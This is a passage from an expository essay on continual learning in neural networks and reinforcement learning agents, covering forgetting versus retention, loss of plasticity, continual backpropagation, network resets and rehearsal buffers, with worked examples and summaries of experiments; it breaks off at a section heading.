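Remembering and learning conflict because an agent has limited compute. It can't process a history that grows forever, so it has to act on a compressed summary, and anything it keeps in that summary takes up room it could have used for something else.

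Under this objective, old information is worth keeping only if it will help the agent make later decisions. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a system that answers questions about computer repairs. As people replace an old model of computer, questions about it become rare, and the system can forget what it knew about that model. Quick relearning can also make up for forgetting. A software engineer who has forgotten a programming language can relearn it at the start of a year-long project and still finish successfully. Some changes follow a pattern, such as the rise in questions about ice cream in summer, so an agent can learn to predict which skills it will need.

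None of this makes forgetting good in itself. Kumar and colleagues describe a common type of system, using electricity price prediction as the example. At the end of each month, the system trains a new network on the previous twelve months of data and discards the old one. They consider this wasteful because the new network gains nothing from the computation used to train its predecessors. The system also can never develop a skill that takes more than a year of data to learn.

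They also define forgetting in terms of the future. Let $U_t$ be the agent's state, meaning everything it carries forward from the past, including its weights and any replay buffer, and let $O_t$ be its latest observation. For a prediction problem that has settled into a steady pattern, with each input independent of the past and an agent that makes the best possible use of what it has stored, the long-run error is

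$$\text{error} = \underbrace{I(\text{future};\,U_{t-1}\mid U_t, O_t)}_{\text{forgetting}} + \underbrace{I(\text{future};\,O_t\mid U_t)}_{\text{failure to learn}}$$

$I(A;B\mid C)$ measures how much *B* reveals about *A* once *C* is known. The first term is information about the future that the agent had a moment ago, no longer has, and can't get from its latest observation. The second is information about the future that the latest observation contained but the agent failed to take in. If an agent forgets an old task that is irrelevant to its future, the first term, which measures forgetting, is zero, even though the agent would completely fail a retention test on that task.

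### An agent with one bit of memory

An agent can sometimes do best by throwing away information that would have been useful. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a source that produces an endless string of 0s and 1s. Each bit differs from the one before it with a fixed probability *p* that the agent doesn't know. The agent predicts each bit and earns a reward of 1 whenever it is right.

With plenty of memory, the agent can count how often the bits change to work out *p*. If *p* is above one half, it predicts a change every time, and otherwise it predicts a repeat. An agent with one bit of memory has no room for the count. Its best option, according to Kumar and colleagues, is to store the latest observation and overwrite it at every step. It then predicts a change or a repeat based on the average value of *p* that its designer expected before seeing any data.

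Suppose the designer thinks there is a three-quarters chance that *p* is 0.8 and a one-quarter chance that it is 0.4. The expected value is 0.7, so the one-bit agent always predicts a change and is right 70% of the time on average. The agent with plenty of memory learns which value is correct, so it is right 80% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second, or 75% on average. The one-bit agent could use its bit to record whether changes are common, but then it couldn't store the last bit, and it would be right only half the time.

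Each bit that the agent overwrites contained some evidence about *p*, but the agent discards it because the latest observation is more useful in the same space. This permanently limits its accuracy. If *p* is 0.4, the one-bit agent will be right 40% of the time, while an agent that knew *p* would be right 60% of the time.

### Tracking

The source in this example never changes, but the one-bit agent keeps replacing what it knows. Researchers call this *tracking*, continually adjusting to the current situation instead of settling on the solution that is best on average. *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (Sutton, Koop and Silver, 2007) showed that tracking can beat every algorithm that settles on a fixed solution, even when the rules of the problem never change.

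Koop (2008), in *Investigating Experience*, describes the experiments in detail. In the simplest, an agent wanders at random among 20 positions, ten in a black region and ten in a white one. It can't see where it is, but it sometimes looks at the colour of its region, and its task is to predict that colour. It has one adjustable number, *w*. Its predicted probability of black is *y*, and it updates *w* each time it looks:

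$$y = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w}}, \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(s - y)$$

Here *s* is 1 for black and 0 for white. The best fixed choice is *w* = 0, which gives black a probability of 50% everywhere and has an average loss of 0.69. If the agent instead starts at *w* = 0 and tracks with a step size $\alpha$ of 8, seeing black raises *w* to 4 and the prediction to 98%. If it next sees white, the prediction drops to about 2%. Each observation almost erases what the agent learned before, but the agent usually stays in one region for a while, so the latest colour is a good guide to the next.

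When the agent looked on 80% of its steps, tracking cut the loss to 0.10. The best loss rose to 0.24 when it looked on half of its steps and to 0.45 when it looked on 20%, because the agent was more likely to have changed region between looks. With very large step sizes, tracking did worse than the fixed solution.

Tracking also beat a fixed solution in Go on a five-by-five board. One program learned a single evaluation of board patterns from 250,000 games against itself. The tracking program started from nothing in each game and, before every move, played 10,000 practice games against itself from the current position. Over 200 games, the tracking program won 62.5% when both programs could recognise only single points, and 86.5% when they could recognise patterns up to three points square. It also used less than half as much computing time. Neither program had enough memory to store the right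 move for every position, and a move that is good in most games can lose a particular one.

Koop's thesis also includes a result that favours long-term memory. Silver tested three versions of the Go program against another program, GnuGo, at its weakest level. The version with only long-term memory won 5% of its games, the version with only short-term memory won 18%, and the version with both won 32%. Tracking was more valuable than long-term memory here, but without what it had learned in earlier games, the combined program would have won little more than half as many games.

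### The big world hypothesis

The agents in these examples were small by design, but Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's *big world hypothesis* (2024) proposes that every agent is in a similar position. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarises the hypothesis as saying that the world will always be too large and complex for an agent to simulate fully. An agent that can't fit the world into its weights has to keep deciding what to maintain and what to forget. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a small agent in a big world, which can do well only if it takes in, retains and discards the right information.

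If the hypothesis is right, no agent can remember everything, even if designers solve the problem of overwriting. A retention score that counts every old task equally then sets a target no agent can reach, and an agent that tries to reach it will use up capacity it needs for its current task.

The hypothesis doesn't justify all forgetting. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview with Sutton and Javed, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". This is compatible with the hypothesis if "catastrophic" refers only to the loss of *useful* information, which is how Kumar and colleagues use the word. A well-designed agent would then still forget, but would choose which information to lose.

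### Three experiments with shuffled digits

Kumar and colleagues tested their view on handwritten digits. They made each task by scrambling the pixels, as in the EWC experiments, and also shuffled the labels, so that all the 3s might become 5s. They did this so that a network could learn as little as possible about one task from another. Every second task was the same one, and each task in between was new and appeared only once. Each task had 400 different images, which arrived in random batches of 16.

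The agents had to label each batch as it arrived, and their score was their average accuracy over the whole stream. At each time step, they took one gradient step on the 16 new images plus 16 from a replay buffer, which held a uniform random sample of everything seen so far. Most experiments used a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each.

In the first experiment, each task lasted 2,000 steps, long enough for the agents to see each image about 80 times and learn the task perfectly. One agent's buffer could hold a million images and the other's only 1,000. The agent with the small buffer quickly forgot the tasks that never returned, while the other remembered them. Their average accuracy was still similar, because neither had to do those tasks again.

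However, the small buffer kept more images from the recurring task than from any other. That task made up half the stream, so it would have filled about half the buffer, or roughly 500 images. Each of the 99 other tasks would have had about five by the end. So the experiment shows that an agent doesn't need to remember tasks that don't recur, but the agent still had stored images from the one that did.

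In the second experiment, both agents had the large buffer, but one erased its network and emptied its buffer after every task. With tasks of 2,000 steps, this agent did worse than the one that remembered, because it spent much of each visit to the recurring task relearning it. With tasks of 20,000 steps, it was only slightly behind, because relearning took up a much smaller share of each visit. This suggests that remembering adds little once tasks last longer than some threshold.

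The third experiment kept the long tasks and shrank the hidden layers from 1,000 units to 100, 25 and then 10, to imitate tighter limits on computation. As the network got smaller, the agent that erased everything began to outperform the one that kept its memory. At 10 units, the remembering agent's accuracy fell as the stream went on. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to loss of plasticity and too little room for both old and new information.

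It's hard to say how much of that advantage came from forgetting. Erasing the network gave the agent fresh, trainable weights, and emptying the buffer meant that it no longer spent half of each batch on old tasks. Testing agents that reset only the weights or only the buffer would have helped to separate the two effects. The resets also came exactly when the task changed, and an agent that has to detect changes itself would sometimes erase its network at the wrong moment.

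The design of the digit experiments rules out most of the dangers that worry defenders of full retention. The problems were supervised, so the agent received the right answer for every image, whatever it guessed, and could always relearn safely. A reinforcement learning agent that forgets a task may also stop visiting the situations it would need to relearn it. Every mistake in the digit experiments counted equally, so they don't test whether an agent can safely forget rare tasks in which mistakes have terrible consequences.

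Kumar and colleagues chose tasks with little in common, so their experiments can't show how much an agent loses by forgetting when old skills help with new tasks. The lack of transfer between their tasks was partly due to the agents' limits. Kumar and colleagues point out that an agent with unlimited computing power could store the images from the first task and then only have to work out how the pixels and labels had been shuffled in each new one. A few examples would rule out most of the possibilities.

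### Does average reward already count rare disasters?

It does when a disaster keeps recurring and the reward includes its full cost. Suppose an agent controls a chemical plant and earns 1 per hour. On average, a coolant leak occurs once every 10,000 hours, and mishandling it costs 5,000. If the agent forgets how to handle leaks and can't relearn in time, it loses 0.5 per hour on average, or half of what it earns. Using the freed capacity to improve everyday control by 0.02 per hour would be a terrible bargain. But if a mishandled leak cost only 100, forgetting would lose 0.01 per hour and the trade would be worth making. In general, the skill is worth keeping if

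$$f \times C > g$$

where *f* is how often the event happens per time step, *C* is the cost of failing at it, and *g* is the reward per step that the agent could gain by using the space for something else.

A single loss, however large, averages out to zero over an infinite life. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. Two agents have the same average reward if they differ only in that one plays badly for its first 10,000 steps. They suspect that a second criterion won't often be necessary, partly because an agent that learns slowly in an ever-changing world keeps losing reward. This reasoning covers slow learning but not a single accident. An accident that destroys the agent does affect the average, since it ends all later reward. But if the agent injures a bystander once and then carries on as before, the average doesn't change.

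Nobody can measure an infinite average, either. Kumar and colleagues approximated it with sequences of limited length, as any experiment must. If leaks occur at random, a test of 5,000 hours has about a 61% chance of containing none. In a test without leaks, the agent that had forgotten how to handle them would score higher than the one that remembered, because it would be slightly better at everyday control. Simulating a leak in a retention test could reveal the difference at once. So even someone who cares only about average reward has a reason to test old skills directly.

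When a customer fine-tunes a language model and the training measures only the customer's own task, the model's safety training can erode. People keep sending harmful requests after the fine-tuning, so refusing them is a recurring task, and a lifetime reward that counted refusals would drop. The erosion is therefore a failure whether the model is judged on retention or on that lifetime reward. This is good evidence for protecting the abilities that people depend on, but it doesn't show that an agent has to keep every task it has learned.

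### What if nobody knows which tasks will return?

In the digit experiments, the recurring task came back on a regular schedule, but designers rarely know so precisely when a real task will return. Kumar and colleagues' objective averages reward over the designer's own beliefs about what will happen, and they acknowledge that designers usually can't write these beliefs down in real applications. The objective can be used to judge what a good agent would do with a forecast, but the designer still has to supply one or build an agent that can learn to make its own.

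An agent with limited capacity will forget some tasks even if it aims to retain them all. Giving every task equal priority amounts to assuming that all are equally likely to matter. A score that weights tasks by their chance of returning would at least make the assumption about their importance explicit.

An agent can also use past experience instead of a forecast to decide what to keep. A buffer that keeps a random sample of all experience gives more space to tasks that have come up more often, but it does badly on rare tasks. If coolant leaks make up one hour in 10,000, a buffer of 1,000 hourly records will contain 0.1 leak records on average, so it will usually contain none. A buffer of a million would hold about 100. An agent with a small buffer would need some other reason to keep records of leaks, such as the size of the loss if it mishandles a leak.

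Forgetting a task that later returns does little harm if the agent can relearn it quickly and safely. If relearning is dangerous, or the old environment no longer exists, the loss may be permanent, and even a small chance that the task will return can justify keeping it. This is the best reply that defenders of retention have to the digit experiments, where relearning was always possible. It supports keeping the skills that would be hardest to recover much more strongly than keeping routine ones that an agent could relearn quickly.

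### Would more memory remove the conflict?

A larger network can sometimes remove the conflict between remembering and adapting. Kumar and colleagues imagine electricity prices that follow one pattern in one season and a different pattern in the other. A large network can learn both patterns and then stop learning, but a small network with room for only one has to relearn each pattern when its season begins, much as people relearn how to fill in their tax forms every year. The third digit experiment also suggests that size matters, since erasing everything became an advantage only as the network shrank.

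However, an agent can forget a task even when it has the capacity to remember it. The two-weight unit described at the start had enough capacity for both of its tasks but still forgot the first.

Storage also costs less than computation. A designer could save a copy of the network before each new task and restore it if the old task came back, which would help when nobody knows what will return. But someone, or some part of the agent, would have to recognise which copy to use, and the copies wouldn't benefit from anything the agent learned later. Kumar and colleagues point out that memory takes computation to use, even when storage is free. If an agent looks up similar examples in an external store, the search takes longer as the store grows. If it picks one of many small networks for each input, it has to score more networks as the collection grows. With a fixed amount of computation per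 step, the agent can eventually use only part of what it has saved.

Researchers disagree about whether any agent could be big enough for the real world. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) describes a setting in which an agent is limited, whatever its capacity, because it is part of its environment. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* notes that extra computing power lets an agent sense the world in finer detail, so greater capacity may also bring more to learn. The same work contrasts the big world hypothesis with the *platonic representation hypothesis*, the idea that AI models converge on a shared picture of reality as they improve. If that is right, an agent could learn how the world works from a rich enough set of simulations and then act in it without further training, and it would have far less need to choose what to forget.

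Old information goes out of date however much memory an agent has. Kumar and colleagues analysed an agent that tracks a slowly drifting number through noisy measurements. The agent moves its estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards each new measurement, so a larger $\alpha$ makes it forget old measurements faster. They limited its memory by restricting how precisely it could store the estimate. The best value of $\alpha$ was smaller when the number drifted more slowly, because old measurements then stayed useful for longer. More memory improved the agent's predictions by letting it store the estimate more precisely, but it didn't change the best value of $\alpha$.

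## Do retained skills help or hinder the learning of new ones?

An old task that never returns may still be worth remembering if it makes new tasks easier to learn. Ring, and Thrun and Mitchell, gave this as the reason for keeping old skills. But retaining old skills could also hinder learning by restricting changes to weights that a new task needs. To find out which happens, researchers have to separate retention from *plasticity*, a network's continuing ability to learn from new data, and from *forward transfer*, the effect of earlier learning on later learning, which can be good or bad.

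An agent can retain old skills without being able to learn new ones, as a network with frozen weights does. It can also stay able to learn without retaining or benefiting from earlier tasks, as a network does when it is reinitialized for each one. When an agent that trains continually gets slower at learning, its old skills may be interfering, the method that protects them may be restricting changes to the weights, or the network may be losing its ability to learn for reasons unrelated to memory.

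### Do networks that forget less learn new tasks faster?

Researchers usually measure forward transfer by how well an agent does on a new task after training on it. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Is forgetting less a good inductive bias for forward transfer?*, object that this measure combines the usefulness of what the network learned earlier with the effect of any restrictions on learning the new task. EWC, for example, limits changes to the weights during training on the new task, so a low score might reflect that limit even if the earlier learning was useful. An earlier study of robot tasks, which they cite, had found that many methods reduced forgetting but also reduced forward transfer.

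Chen and colleagues removed the restraint from the test. After a network finished task *j*, they froze everything except its output layer and trained a temporary output layer on *k* examples of each class in task *j*+1. The accuracy of this temporary classifier was their measure of forward transfer. They then went back to training the network in the normal way. They measured forgetting as

$$\text{Fgt}_i = \frac{1}{i-1}\sum_{j=1}^{i-1}\big[\text{Acc}(i,j) - \text{Acc}(j,j)\big]$$

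where $\text{Acc}(i,j)$ is accuracy on task *j* just after training on task *i*. A negative score means that the network has lost accuracy on old tasks.

Researchers trained the same type of image classifier in several ways, including plain training on one task after another, rehearsal from a small buffer, joint training on all data so far, and a simplified version of MAML. Networks that forgot less usually transferred better to new tasks. In a stream of 20 tasks made from CIFAR-100 images, with five examples per class, the rank correlation between retention and transfer was 0.92, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In a stream of 100 tasks made from ImageNet, it was 0.85. In a different division of CIFAR-100, where every task contained one class from each of the same 20 broad categories, it was only 0.30 and not statistically significant.

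The correlation doesn't prove that remembering caused the better transfer. The two methods that tended to forget least, joint training and the MAML variant, also trained on all the old data while learning each new task. Training on a wider range of images could have produced both good memory and good features. Chen and colleagues suggest instead that networks which forget less have more diverse features, which separate classes better. This fits some of their results but not the 20-task stream, which had the strongest correlation. In that stream, average forgetting ranged from about 3 to 26 percentage points, but the diversity scores all fell between 224 and 226, a gap smaller than any of their margins of error.

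In one exception, the networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, and the method that transferred best fitted each new output layer before changing the rest of the network. On five tasks made from CIFAR-10, this method lost 3.4 points of accuracy on earlier tasks, compared with 1.4 for the MAML variant, but it kept more of its original ability on ImageNet. Memory of the broad early training helped here, and a test of the recent tasks alone would not have measured it.

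### Losing a skill before the agent can use it

A reinforcement learning agent can lose a useful skill before it reaches a situation that calls for it, because, unlike an image classifier, it gets only the data that its own actions produce. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) describes how this happens.

Suppose a robot arm can already pick up and place objects, and its new task is to open a drawer and then move an object. Until it can open the drawer, all its new experience comes from trying to open it. Each update changes weights that the picking skill also depends on, and the arm gets no experience of picking that would correct the damage. By the time it can open the drawer, it has forgotten how to move the object. An agent that has learned to imitate an expert slightly imperfectly has a similar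 problem. Its small errors add up, so it rarely gets far into the task, and its behaviour in the later parts deteriorates while it practises the early ones.

Wołczyk and colleagues studied the imitation case in NetHack, a game set in a dungeon whose levels differ every time. They started with a network that had learned to copy AutoAscend, a rule-based program, from 115 billion steps of play. The network scored over 5,000 points but rarely left the first level. Ordinary fine-tuning made it worse, and it did not recover. They then added a penalty for departing from the pretrained policy:

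$$L_{\text{keep}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\big[\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_*(s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(s)\big)\big]$$

Here $\pi_*$ is the pretrained policy, $\pi_\theta$ is the current one, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much their action probabilities differ. *D* is the set of situations where the penalty applies. A method called kickstarting uses the situations the agent is currently visiting, while behavioural cloning uses a stored set that the pretrained policy learned from. With kickstarting, the agent scored over 10,000 points, twice the previous best for a neural network.

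Wołczyk and colleagues pretrained an agent on Room 7 and later rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which the player crosses a series of rooms full of traps. They then had it play from the first room. During ordinary fine-tuning, its success rate in Room 7 dropped considerably. The rate began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent started reaching Room 7 again, but never returned to its pretrained level. With behavioural cloning or EWC, the success rate stayed stable. Cloning also helped the agent learn the whole game faster and play it better. EWC sped up learning too, but the agent's average return levelled off lower than with cloning.

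The benefit of pretraining was lost most completely on a four-stage robot task, where the pretrained agent could do the last two stages but not the first two. After ordinary fine-tuning, it did no better than an agent trained from scratch. With behavioural cloning, it completed all four stages 80% of the time. The forgetting occurred at every network size tested.

These results matter even to someone who doesn't value retention for its own sake, because Wołczyk and colleagues judged the agents only by how well they did on the new task. They tested old skills, such as getting through Room 7, to explain that performance. Forgetting lowered the agents' reward because the new task required the old skill later on. The results are therefore evidence for keeping skills that are part of the new task, but they don't show whether keeping unrelated skills helps.

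Protecting old behaviour in the wrong situations does harm. Kickstarting failed completely on *Montezuma's Revenge* and the robot task because it made the agent copy the pretrained policy in early rooms and stages that pretraining had never covered. Behavioural cloning left the agent free to learn there. In NetHack, kickstarting had trouble preserving the agent's ability to solve a box-pushing puzzle deeper in the dungeon, which the agent's early play never reached. Solving the puzzle brings no immediate reward but unlocks valuable equipment. Cloning preserved the skill better by rehearsing the expert's solutions. Wołczyk and colleagues warn that protecting a poor old policy can stop the agent from improving.

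### Networks that gradually stop learning

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) showed in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that a network often gets worse at learning new tasks even when it is free to overwrite old skills. We wouldn't expect this if old skills mainly got in the way. They made thousands of tasks from pairs of ImageNet categories, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. For each task, the network went through 1,200 training images 250 times and then took a test on 200 new images from the same two categories. The tasks didn't get harder, nobody retested the network on old ones, and no penalty protected what it had learned.

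The networks got up to 88% of test images right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did only slightly better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, or did worse. The step size affected when performance began to fall, but it fell severely across a wide range of settings. Dohare and colleagues did not measure how much these networks had forgotten, but the result shows that freedom to forget isn't enough to keep a network able to learn.

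In another experiment, Dohare and colleagues ruled out forgetting as an explanation by continuing to train a network on all its old classes as they added new ones. The network learned to recognise five classes of image from CIFAR-100, then ten, and so on up to 100. At each stage, they compared it with a new network trained from scratch on the same classes. The experienced network did better at first. After 40 classes it began to lose this advantage, then fell increasingly behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. Earlier learning had helped the network while its loss of plasticity was still small. A test at a single stage could therefore have shown either benefit or harm.

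In reinforcement learning, the decline can be total. Dohare and colleagues used PPO, a standard algorithm, to train a simulated four-legged "ant" robot to walk forwards, and changed the floor's friction every two million steps. The agent learned well until the first change and then did worse and worse. When the friction was kept constant instead, the agent's average performance rose for about three million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, it was failing in every episode.

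The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* reports that some researchers consider loss of plasticity an artefact of sudden boundaries between tasks. But the agent in the constant-friction experiment lost plasticity without such boundaries, although its data still changed as its behaviour changed. Sudden boundaries may speed up the loss, but they aren't necessary for it, at least in reinforcement learning.

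The ant was relearning a single skill, but Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* that agents cycling through a series of Atari games also lost the ability to learn good policies. Amii, the Alberta research institute behind much of this work, notes that affected agents also fail to relearn what they have forgotten. This undermines the argument that forgetting is acceptable because an agent can relearn quickly.

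### How continual backpropagation restores plasticity

Dohare and colleagues found that many units in the declining networks had become *dormant*, meaning they were active less than 1% of the time. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If that happens for every input the network sees, the gradient for the unit's weights is also zero, so training can't reactivate it. Other units had become too similar to one another to add anything, and the weights had kept growing.

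Their remedy, *continual backpropagation*, is ordinary training plus an occasional replacement of the least useful units. It works as follows:

1. After each gradient step, the algorithm updates a usefulness score for every hidden unit.
2. It considers only units older than a set age, so that new ones have time to become useful.
3. It replaces a tiny fraction of these, starting with the lowest score. A replaced unit gets random incoming weights, as at the start of training, and outgoing weights of zero.

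The score of unit *i* in a layer is a running average of its contribution to the next layer:

$$u_i \leftarrow \eta\,u_i + (1-\eta)\,|h_i|\,\sum_{k} |w_{ik}|$$

Here $h_i$ is the unit's output, $w_{ik}$ is the weight from it to unit *k* in the next layer, and $\eta$ is 0.99. A unit scores close to zero if its output stays at zero or its outgoing weights are very small. A new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so it can't affect the network's output until training changes them. Replacements are rare. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the algorithm replaced about one of the last layer's 512 units every 200 updates.

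Continual backpropagation outperformed the other methods on the ImageNet pairs and eliminated the loss of plasticity on CIFAR-100. On the ant problems, Dohare and colleagues combined it with *L2 regularisation*, which pulls all weights towards zero, because the results were otherwise too sensitive to the settings. With both methods, the ant adapted to each change of friction with little or no loss of plasticity, and with constant friction it kept improving throughout the 50 million steps.

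They conclude that lasting plasticity requires a random component that gradient descent lacks. But in their own ImageNet experiments, a network trained with L2 regularisation, which has no random component, kept getting better at learning new tasks over at least 5,000 of them. Small weights may therefore be enough to maintain plasticity in some problems. On the ant with constant friction, L2 regularisation alone reduced the damage but made the weights too small for the agent to commit to good behaviour.

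Other remedies act on the dormant units directly. Abbas and colleagues replaced the usual units with ones that output both the positive and the negative part of their input, so that one of the two is active whenever the input isn't zero. Researchers disagree about normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network within a steady range. Dohare and colleagues found that normalisation and the popular Adam optimiser both made loss of plasticity worse. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* lists layer normalisation among the common techniques that substantially reduce it. Some of the disagreement may arise because "normalisation" covers several techniques. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) cites work from 2025 which suggests that replacing units adds to the benefit of normalisation.

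Restoring plasticity helps an agent only if a lack of plasticity is limiting it. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) added continual backpropagation to an algorithm called TD3 and tested it on simulated robots in continually changing surroundings. The combination generally did no better than TD3 alone, and the paper concludes that the agents' main problem was a lack of stability. This needn't contradict the ant results, because TD3 trains on old experience from a replay buffer and PPO doesn't. Dohare and colleagues also say that loss of plasticity may not appear when there are only a few tasks.

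### Is forgetting "totally curable"?

Sutton, who worked on continual backpropagation, believes that the ideas behind it can also solve forgetting. He was referring to those ideas when he called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in the Sequoia Capital interview, published in August 2026. He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually from their own experience.

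Dohare and colleagues did not test retention, so their experiments can't support this claim. They tested the ImageNet network on each task right after training it on that task, and they never stopped training the CIFAR-100 network on the old classes.

*Evaluating Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks Trained with Continual Backpropagation* (Jučas, 2025), a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, tested retention directly. It compared continual backpropagation with plain gradient descent, Adam, L2 regularisation and *Shrink and Perturb*, which shrinks all the weights slightly and adds random noise. Networks trained with continual backpropagation forgot significantly more than those trained with any of the other methods, both when each task appeared once and when old tasks returned periodically.

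The reason may be the usefulness score, which measures how much a unit contributes to the *current* task. A unit that an old task depends on may be inactive during a new one, and its score shrinks by 1% with every update. After 500 updates, less than 1% of the old score is left. The algorithm may then replace the unit, because its score looks the same as that of a unit that was never useful. This gives the network a fresh unit for learning but removes part of an old skill.

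Jučas tried three gentler versions. One shrinks a unit's weights and adds noise instead of replacing them, another replaces units only in the first hidden layer, and the last resets only some of a chosen unit's weights. All three reduced forgetting with little loss of plasticity. Jučas also describes a method by Elsayed and Mahmood that estimates which weights matter most for past learning and changes those less than the rest. These results give some support to preserving useful parts of a network and varying the others. But this depends on knowing which parts will be useful later, which can't be determined from a score based on recent activity. "Totally curable" is wrong as a claim about continual backpropagation in its published form, and an unconfirmed prediction about where its ideas could lead.

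### Resetting a network on purpose

Some researchers deliberately make agents forget. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues sought to counter agents' tendency to rely too heavily on their earliest experience. They periodically reset part or all of the network to random weights but kept the replay buffer, so the agent could use its past experience to train the new weights. This forgetting is much milder than in Kumar and colleagues' digit experiments, where the reset agent also emptied its buffer.

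Later methods try to lose less. According to *FIRE* (2026), resets that move weights back towards their original values are hard to tune. If they are mild they don't restore plasticity, and if they are aggressive they erase useful knowledge. FIRE instead looks for the smallest change that makes a layer easy to train again. For a layer with weight matrix *W*, the problem is roughly

$$\min_{W'} \;\lVert W' - W\rVert_F^2 \quad \text{subject to}\quad W'^{\top}W' = I$$

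The first part is the squared distance from the old weights, which serves as a measure of lost knowledge. The condition requires the new matrix to preserve the length of every input, so that the layer doesn't amplify some directions and suppress others. If *W* multiplies one direction by 3 and another by 0.1, the new matrix multiplies both by 1 and still maps them to the same output directions.

FIRE beat both standard resets and training without resets on image recognition, a small language model, simulated humanoid robots and Atari games. This suggests that resets help mostly by making weights trainable and that the forgetting is a side effect. FIRE is designed to preserve as much old knowledge as possible, so it should have lost the advantage of a reset if that advantage came from forgetting. In a related approach, *Calibrated Partial Resets*, from July 2026, scores units by their usefulness,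 as continual backpropagation does, but resets them by degrees instead of completely.

### Measuring forgetting without old tasks

The experiments so far that measure forgetting all do so by testing old tasks. *Forgetting is Everywhere*, first released in November 2025, argues that a drop in accuracy on an old task combines the loss of old knowledge with any help or harm from new knowledge, and that an agent can also lose knowledge that no test covers.

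The paper's alternative is to let a learner train on its own predictions. These contain nothing that the learner doesn't already know, so on average they shouldn't change what it predicts. If they do, the update has lost information. Let *q* be the learner's predictions about the future, and let $q^*_k$ be its average predictions after *k* updates on data that it generated itself. The *propensity to forget* is

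$$\Gamma_k(t) = D\big(q\,\|\,q^*_k\big)$$

where *D* measures the difference between the two.

Suppose a learner estimates a coin's chance of heads by counting, starting with an imaginary count of one head and one tail. After three real heads and one real tail, it puts the chance at 4/6, or two thirds. If it imagines another toss, it gets heads two thirds of the time, which raises its estimate to 5/7, and tails one third of the time, which lowers it to 4/7. The average of these estimates, weighted by how often each occurs, is still exactly two thirds. This learner follows the rules of probability exactly, and the paper proves that such *Bayesian* learners never forget in this sense, even though every observation changes their estimates.

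Koop's colour-tracking agent, by contrast, predicted black with 98.2% probability after seeing black once. If it trained on one colour drawn from that prediction, its probability for black would fall to 96.7% on average, because a rare white would remove almost all its confidence and the much more common blacks could add very little.

The paper measured this quantity in small neural networks and found forgetting in every kind of learning it tested, even when the data came from a single unchanging source. Forgetting rose sharply when the task changed. In an agent that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart, forgetting rose and fell with the error in its reward estimates, so forgetting was highest while the agent was taking in the most new information.

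To test whether forgetting slows learning, the paper varied the number of parameters in a network and its *momentum*, a setting that carries part of each weight change over into the next. It measured training efficiency by how quickly the error fell over all of training. Efficiency was highest with a moderate amount of forgetting. Networks that forgot too little adapted slowly, and learning became unstable in those that forgot too much.

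This is evidence that some forgetting accompanies efficient learning, but it doesn't prove that forgetting causes it. Momentum and network size affect learning speed in many ways, and forgetting may change along with them. The comparison also used error on the training data, so it can't show whether the networks that forgot more would have been better or worse prepared for a later task.

The proof about Bayesian learners limits what the result could mean, because it shows that a learner that could calculate its beliefs exactly would adapt fully without forgetting anything. Neural networks only approximate this, and with gradient descent they overwrite some old information whenever they take in new information. The paper identifies only one other learner with a forgetting score of zero, and that learner ignores new data altogether. It is not known whether any practical update rule could come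 close to zero and still learn quickly.

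## What does rehearsal preserve, and which experience is worth rehearsing?

Gradient descent overwrites old learning because the old data no longer affect the update. Rehearsal puts some of those data back:

1. The agent stores some of its experience in a buffer as it arrives.
2. At each update, it draws a random batch from the buffer.
3. It mixes that batch with new experience.
4. It changes its weights to reduce the loss on both:

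$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\big[(1-\rho)\,\nabla L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \rho\,\nabla L_{\text{stored}}(\theta)\big]$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of old data in the mix. Old tasks influence the update only through the examples in the buffer, so how well rehearsal protects those tasks depends on what the examples preserve, as *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points out.

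### What stays in a full buffer

The simplest buffer discards its oldest item whenever a new one arrives, so a long task eventually pushes out everything before it. *Reservoir sampling* avoids this. Once a buffer of size *B* is full, the agent stores the *T*-th item with probability *B/T* and deletes a stored item at random to make room. Every item seen so far then has the same chance, *B/T*, of being in the buffer.

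To see why, suppose this is true after *T* items. The next item enters with probability $B/(T+1)$ and replaces any particular stored item with probability $1/B$. A stored item therefore survives with probability $T/(T+1)$, and

$$\frac{B}{T}\times\frac{T}{T+1} = \frac{B}{T+1}$$

The sample is fair, but each task's share of it shrinks as more tasks arrive. Suppose the buffer holds 1,000 items, each task supplies 10,000, and every update draws 16 items from the buffer.

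| Tasks so far | Stored items per task | Items per update from any one task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 16 |
| 2 | 500 | 8 |
| 5 | 200 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.16 |

After 100 tasks, the agent rehearses a given task about once every six updates, using the same ten items each time. A buffer that discards its oldest items would contain only the last tenth of the latest task.

### Four ways to park a car

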